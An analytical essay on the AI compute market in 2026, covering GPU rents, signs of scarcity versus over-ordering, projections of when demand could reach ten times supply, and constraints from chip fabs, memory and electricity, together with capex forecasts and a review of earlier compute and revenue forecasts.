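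OpenAI's figures have also been hard to interpret. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October the company put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. Most ChatGPT users also bring in very little revenue. OpenAI expected its new advertising business to earn $1 billion in a year, or about a dollar for each of its roughly one billion weekly users. Serving these users takes chips, but their use would shrink quickly if they had to pay.

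### Telling scarcity from over-ordering

A chip shortage and a market where everyone has ordered twice can look alike for a while, since both can produce full order books, long waits and rising rents. The difference appears when customers start to receive their chips.

| Sign | If chips are scarce | If buyers have over-ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled orders and leases | Rare, and another customer takes over at the same price | Common as soon as waiting times get shorter |
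| Resale of reserved capacity | Holders can resell at a profit | Holders accept a discount to get out of contracts |
| Idle chips | Chips wait for buildings or electricity | Powered chips wait for customers |
| Rents on older chips | They hold up or rise, because buyers take whatever they can get | They fall first, because buyers prefer new chips |

For most of 2026, the signs pointed to scarcity. The price of renting an H100 rose 22% in a month to $3.28 in early September, four years after Nvidia introduced the chip. Older chips normally lose value when better ones appear, and 정 attributes the increase to companies that couldn't get enough of Nvidia's newer models.

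Several signs of over-ordering have appeared since mid-November. Brokers believe some AI start-ups reserved more servers than they need and are now trying to rent them out, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. A few days earlier, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. Parekh reports that by the end of November, Ornn's index had fallen 24% for the B300 since mid-October, and 16% for the H200 and 9% for the B200 since early November.

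Some of this has a political cause. A new American rule stops Chinese companies from using advanced chips in data centres abroad, so those data centres need other customers. Finn Puklowski, who runs the neocloud General Compute, estimates that the rule might return 1 gigawatt of computing power to the market but doesn't expect an extreme glut. A gigawatt of GB200s is 1.2 million H100-equivalents, about 3% of the compute likely to be running at the end of 2026. If customers had been waiting for ten times the world's supply at November's rents, they would have taken that 3% immediately and rents would not have fallen.

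It is too early to call this a glut. SpaceX's asking price for the H200s that Anthropic gave up is about $5 an hour for early 2027. That is 23% below the market rate in late November but above the $4.56 that Ornn reported for an H200 in September. Analysts at Ornn and at Silicon Data, which publishes another rental index, told TechCrunch that they saw no lasting fall in demand after the new rule. Rents have fallen from a peak but remain well above their summer level.

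The investor Leopold Aschenbrenner, who has a large stake in Anthropic, thinks the market is badly wrong to treat high GPU rents as an ordinary commodity cycle. He expects AI that improves itself to push rents to hundreds of dollars an hour per GPU, a forecast that depends on demand that doesn't exist yet. At an elasticity of 1.2, a rent of about $61 an hour for a B200 would imply a tenfold shortage at today's price, so his forecast implies a much larger one.

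## Projecting whether demand outgrows supply

Rents in late 2026 suggest that customers would want about twice the available compute at 2025 prices. Demand could reach ten times supply if it keeps growing faster, but a modest change in either growth rate can move the date when that happens by years.

### How long a tenfold gap takes to open

Suppose that demand multiplies by d each year at an unchanged price, and supply by s. The shortfall ratio then multiplies by d/s each year. Starting from balance, it reaches ten when (d/s)^t = 10, which gives:

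t = ln 10 ÷ ln(d/s)

Here t is the time in years and ln is the natural logarithm. If demand grows fourfold a year and supply threefold, t is 2.303 ÷ 0.288, or 8 years. If demand is already twice supply, the ratio only has to rise fivefold to reach ten, so ln 5 replaces ln 10 and t is 5.6 years.

| Yearly growth in demand | Yearly growth in supply | Years to a tenfold gap, from balance | Years, if demand is already twice supply |
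|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3.3× | 12.0 | 8.4 |
| 4× | 3× | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| 4× | 2.5× | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| 5× | 2.5× | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 3× | 2.5× | 12.6 | 8.8 |
| 2.5× | 2.5× | never | never |

The 3.3-fold rate is the average growth in the world's total computing capacity since 2022, and the 2.5-fold rate is the growth Epoch AI found in quarterly additions to that capacity since 2024. If additions keep growing at a steady rate, the total will eventually grow at the same rate, so 2.5 is probably the better guide to the next few years.

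The formula assumes a constant price, but in a free market the price would change. If demand grew fourfold a year and supply threefold, with an elasticity of 1.2, rents would rise about 27% a year to keep the market in balance. After eight years they would be nearly seven times as high.

### A calculator that finds a tenfold gap in two years

A Stanford course offers an online calculator in which the gap opens much faster. By default, demand for compute grows 310% a year, so it multiplies by 4.1. Supply grows only as fast as the slowest of four inputs: chip production (45% a year), network speed (35%), memory bandwidth (28%) and energy (15%). Energy is the slowest, so supply multiplies by 1.15 a year. By the formula, a market that starts in balance would be ten times short after 1.8 years.

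The same rule greatly underestimates past growth. At 15% a year, the world's compute would have grown by about half between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. At the 3.3-fold yearly rate in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, it grew about 36-fold.

Much of the error comes from treating power as if it were compute, even though new chips do about 40% more work per watt each year.

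AI companies can also take a larger share of data-centre power from other uses. The calculator's 15% annual growth matches Epoch AI's central estimate from 2024 for all data centres in the United States, most of which did not serve AI. Epoch AI expected their total capacity to grow from 40 gigawatts to about 90 by 2030. If other uses grew by 8% a year, AI could have about 30 of those 90 gigawatts, up from 3 at the end of 2023. AI's capacity would then grow by 47% a year while the total grew by 15%.

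Even 47% has turned out to be too low. At the efficiency of OpenAI's fleet, the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 would need about 18 gigawatts. If 72% of them were in the United States, they would need about 13 gigawatts, and AI power capacity there would have roughly doubled in each of the two years after 2023.

| Supply growth used in the calculation | Yearly factor | Years to a tenfold gap if demand grows 4.1× |
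|---|---|---|
| Power for all US data centres | 1.15 | 1.8 |
| Power for AI data centres, as Epoch AI projected in 2024 | 1.47 | 2.2 |
| The same, with 40% more work per watt each year | 2.06 | 3.3 |
| World compute over the latest year | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| World compute, average since 2022 | 3.3 | 10.6 |

The memory and network figures describe how much faster each generation of equipment gets, but leave out the growing number of chips. If each chip's memory bandwidth improves 28% a year and the number of chips grows 65% a year, total bandwidth more than doubles annually.

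The calculator also compares growth rates where it should compare amounts. Suppose a country has 100 chips and enough electricity for 300. If the number of chips doubles every year and the electricity supply grows by 15% a year, electricity is the slowest-growing input from the start. But it doesn't limit how many chips can run until the end of the second year, when there are 400 chips and enough electricity for 397.

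The course describes the calculator as "a pedagogical toy, not a forecasting model" and acknowledges that it treats its inputs as independent. The calculator is useful for showing students that a bottleneck can move from chips to power. Its result of −295% a year is one growth rate minus another, so it doesn't measure the size of a shortage.

### How fast is demand growing?

The demand side of such calculations is even weaker, because analysts often measure demand by the compute people have used, which can't exceed supply. If every chip is busy and the number of chips triples, use triples too, whether customers wanted three times as much compute or thirty. The growth of a single lab's compute can instead overstate growth in total demand, since a lab can grow faster than the world by taking chips from others.

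Rents offer a rough way around this. Growth in demand at a fixed price equals growth in supply multiplied by (new rent ÷ old rent)^elasticity. Running capacity probably grew from 16 million to 39 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or 2.4-fold. Blackwell chips rented in early December for $2.65 or $3.57 an hour per H100-equivalent, depending on the index, compared with $1.95 in 2025. At an elasticity of 1.2, demand at a fixed price therefore grew 3.5- to 5-fold.

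If both rates continued, demand at 2025 prices would be ten times supply in about two to five years. This projection is the best numerical argument for an eventual tenfold gap, but it extrapolates from one exceptional year and assumes the market was in balance in 2025. It also compares long contracts with short-term rents, which overstates the increase. Rents also fell in November.

The projection also depends on the unit used to measure capacity. Google's monthly tokens grew at least 6.5-fold in the year to May 2026. If world demand grew at that rate, a tenfold gap would take 2.5 years to open against raw computing capacity, which grew 2.6-fold in a recent year. But Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that capacity to run agents grew faster than raw compute. Against agent capacity, the gap would take 6.7 years to open.

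Growth in demand may also slow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents four plausible scenarios for 2030, which the OECD worked on with Bengio and colleagues. They range from a halt in progress to systems that match people at most mental work. A large fall in AI investment could cause a halt. If models stopped improving, customers could still find new uses for them, but fourfold growth in demand every year would be hard to explain.

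### Why supply takes longer to expand as it grows

A lab that wants a few more chips can rent them today. One that wants far more may have to wait for somebody to build a data centre, a power station or a chip factory. Epoch AI estimated how the wait depends on the amount a lab invests in compute:

| What limits the lab | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
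| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Epoch AI expects this to slow scaling because investors prefer to spend in stages. They might fund one tenfold increase, see what customers will pay for the resulting models, and then decide whether to fund the next. Longer lead times make them wait longer for that evidence.

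Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which had more than $15 billion of compute in mid-2025. If that compute followed the trend of growing 2.2-fold a year, it would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030, or around 2035 with longer lead times.

There are good objections. Investors may not wait for a finished product if tests or early sales give them enough confidence. Builders can also work much faster than usual, as xAI did when it finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Epoch AI accepts that the effect could be smaller than it estimated, but still expects a slowdown.

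OpenAI's spending on compute hasn't slowed down yet. Greg Brockman testified that it would reach $50 billion in 2026, about three times the 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI. That is well above the 2.2-fold trend. But OpenAI can still rent from data centres that other companies began years ago, so this is only a weak test of what will happen when it needs new chip factories.

### Memory, packaging and chip factories

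AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, made of memory chips stacked beside the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the two. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, expected these to limit growth in chip production to about 1.65-fold a year through 2027. With chip performance also improving 1.35-fold a year, new compute would grow about 2.2-fold a year.

Memory was still a constraint in October 2026, when Jon Peddie Research (2026) described the AI processor market with the phrase "memory sets the pace". But supply can jump when one buyer gets priority. Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, according to Epoch AI.

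Dean thought that factories for the processors themselves would not limit supply before 2028. In 2023, AI chips used at most 3% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Even if output doubled every year, AI chips would need no more than about 40% of those lines in 2027. AI chip designers could therefore expand by taking capacity from makers of phones and computers, as data centres have taken power from other uses.

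This spare room may be running out sooner. The research firm Counterpoint found that AI demand for both advanced chipmaking and packaging still exceeded supply in the third quarter, according to Voltgrid News' *TSMC Hits 75% of Pure-Play Foundry Revenue in Q3* (2026).

Dean expects a shortage of factory capacity to slow growth in the number of chips to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027. If the chips kept improving at the same rate, new compute would grow only 1.7-fold a year. If demand started out equal to supply and kept growing fourfold a year, it would then reach ten times supply in less than three years. A company that decides to build a new factory at the end of 2026 is unlikely to reach full production before 2030 or 2031, so most of the supply until then has to come from existing factories and their upgrades.

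But forecasts of chip production vary widely. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cites estimates that output will grow between 1.3-fold and 2-fold a year, which gives 7.4 million to 144 million chips in 2030. The highest figure is almost 20 times the lowest, so an analyst could create or remove a projected tenfold shortage in 2030 by choosing a different growth rate within that range.

### Electricity and local opposition

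Data centres used about 4.5% of US electricity in mid-2026. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expects a share between 9.5% and 15% by 2030, with a central estimate of 11.8% (Marshall, 2026, *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*). These figures include data centres not used for AI. For AI alone, the median forecast in a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute was 7.4% by the end of 2030.

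The credit rating agency Moody's estimates that the United States will need 45 gigawatts of new generation for data centres through 2030, costing $110 billion (The Straits Times' *America’s AI boom needs $140b in new power plants, new estimate shows* (2026); the title gives the cost in Singapore dollars). More than 30 gigawatts would come from natural gas. About 30% of the total would be at the data centres, where it wouldn't have to wait for a grid connection.

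The time needed to build power plants is a bigger obstacle than their cost. Based on Moody's figures, a plant costs $2.4 billion per gigawatt, or about $2.9 billion per gigawatt of IT power once cooling and other overheads are included. The chips and buildings cost $38 billion per gigawatt, so a developer could pay twice the normal price for a plant and add only about 8% to the cost of the project. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis concluded that a company willing to pay for new power stations could get far more electricity if it planned three to five years ahead.

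Some of the delay is political. Arshad reports that voters rejected data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026. Opponents are more likely to force a vote where a project is already unpopular, so these results probably overstate national opposition. Still, 61% of American adults in a summer survey opposed new data centres in their area. A developer that loses a vote has to find another site, negotiate a new power connection and apply for new permits.

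Residents have a financial reason to object. Arshad cites a study of four electricity grids in which data centres paid for only 38% of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs that their growth caused in 2025. Some states now require data centres to bring their own power. That requirement may reduce opposition over electricity bills, but it makes developers depend on deliveries of gas turbines and other equipment.

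Supply constraints are unlikely to stop the largest training runs from growing before 2030. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that, at current growth rates, these runs will need 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030, and that American construction can probably support runs of around 10 gigawatts. If the trend continues, the largest run that year would use 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. According to the report, 100,000 times is technically possible if investment continues.

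That finding concerns only one very large customer. A training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would take about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, or 40% of what all the chips running at the end of 2026 could do in a year. The developer could have enough compute for that run while many other customers had too little.

### How labs have outgrown the world's supply

OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's roughly tripled, which was possible because OpenAI started with a small share. To illustrate how long such growth can last, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's compute and continue to quadruple theirs each year while the total triples. Their share would then rise by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and passing 80% in five.

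Other users would still get more compute during those five years. Their share would fall from 80% to 16%, but the total would grow 243-fold, so their compute would more than double each year on average. In the sixth year, the two labs would need 112% of the world's compute.

The limit may come sooner. Epoch AI cites forecasts that the two labs' computing power will again grow about fourfold in 2026, from 2.9 million H100-equivalents to nearly 12 million, or 30% of the world's likely total. If they keep quadrupling each year while the total grows only 2.4-fold, they will need all of it about two and a half years after the end of 2026. OpenAI seems to plan for slower growth. It expects its power capacity to reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and 12 gigawatts would mean 2.5-fold yearly growth from 2025.

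Once the labs can no longer increase their share of the world's compute, their own compute can grow only as fast as the total. If each dollar buys 49% more performance every year, fourfold annual growth would require companies to increase their spending on chips and data centres 2.7-fold a year. Epoch AI starts from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which would grow at that rate to about $7 trillion in 2029, or around 7% of the world's economic output.

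Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI made the whole economy grow dramatically faster. Otherwise the labs' growth has to slow. The labs could still improve their models, because even constant spending would keep adding chips for years, and the chips and training methods would get better. Researchers who had planned for fourfold growth would feel a severe shortage, but their employers could not afford what the researchers wanted.

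### What companies plan to spend

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, the four largest American spenders, were still accelerating their investment in the autumn of 2026. Together they invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Microsoft lowered its plan for the year by $5 billion only because other companies were late in delivering data centre capacity.

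Forecasters expect slower growth in 2027. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that the research firm TrendForce expects investment by nine American and Chinese companies to rise 106% in 2026, to $957 billion, and another 60% in 2027, to more than $1.5 trillion. Goldman Sachs expects the five largest American companies to invest $1.2 trillion in 2027, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026). Goldman's strategists calculate that those five companies will need about $300 billion a year in AI revenue to break even.

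If spending grows by 60% and each dollar buys 49% more performance, companies will add about 2.4 times as much compute in 2027 as in 2026, which is close to the recent rate. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) attributes part of the extra spending to more expensive components, so the 2.4 estimate may be too high. If prices rise enough to cancel the improvement in chips, the compute added will grow only 1.6-fold.

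These spending forecasts are hard to reconcile with the forecasts for power. At $38 billion per gigawatt, $1.5 trillion would pay for 39 gigawatts of IT power. If 72% of that capacity were in the United States, those data centres would need about 34 gigawatts, three-quarters of the new generating capacity that Moody's expects there through 2030.

Part of the $1.5 trillion will go to things other than AI, and existing power plants have spare capacity outside peak hours. Even so, probably either the power forecast is too low or some chips will sit unused until there is electricity to run them. If chips sit unused, there could be a shortage of working compute and a surplus of chips at the same time.

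### How earlier forecasts did

Dean's forecast is part of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that describes extremely rapid progress in AI. Its compute forecast has been slightly low so far, although many readers considered the scenario far too aggressive. Dean expected 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and companies had sold about 20 million by then. The forecast for the end of 2026 is 40 million, compared with nearly 50 million if sales have followed their recent trend.

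The forecast for the end of 2027 is 100 million H100-equivalents. If companies sold 30 million in 2026 and sell 1.6 to 2.4 times as many in 2027, the cumulative total will be between about 98 and 122 million. The forecast therefore looks likely to be right about the number of chips sold, though fewer will be running.

Dean underestimated the cost, forecasting that the world would spend $600 billion on AI data centres in 2026. TrendForce estimates that nine companies alone are spending $957 billion. Even if a quarter of that has nothing to do with AI, about $720 billion remains.

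In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also judged that compute growth was mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest training run. They helped write the scenario they were grading, but they were willing to mark it down. They found that overall progress on numerical measures was about 65% as fast as predicted, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

Revenue forecasts were further off. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed predictions from the previous 18 months and found that most forecasters had expected too little.

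| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Dean: AI chips sold by the end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | About 20 million |
| *AI 2027*: OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| *AI 2027*: annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Superforecasters: annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
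| Todd: annualised frontier AI revenue, end of 2026 | $225 billion | Probably too high |

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. In a separate survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite, forecasters underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue for 2025 by a factor of about two.

Todd's own revenue forecast may be the exception. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $108 billion. The forecast of $225 billion by December would require them to roughly double that rate in a few months, or other developers to make up the difference.

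Compute has thus grown about as fast as one of the most aggressive forecasts, while revenue has grown much faster than most people expected. If buyers planned their chip orders around similar revenue forecasts, demand would have outgrown supply by a factor of about two, close to the gap inferred from rents. Buyers didn't underestimate demand by anything like a factor of ten. But all these forecasts cover less than two years of a boom, and forecasters who have learned to raise their estimates could easily estimate too high when growth slows.
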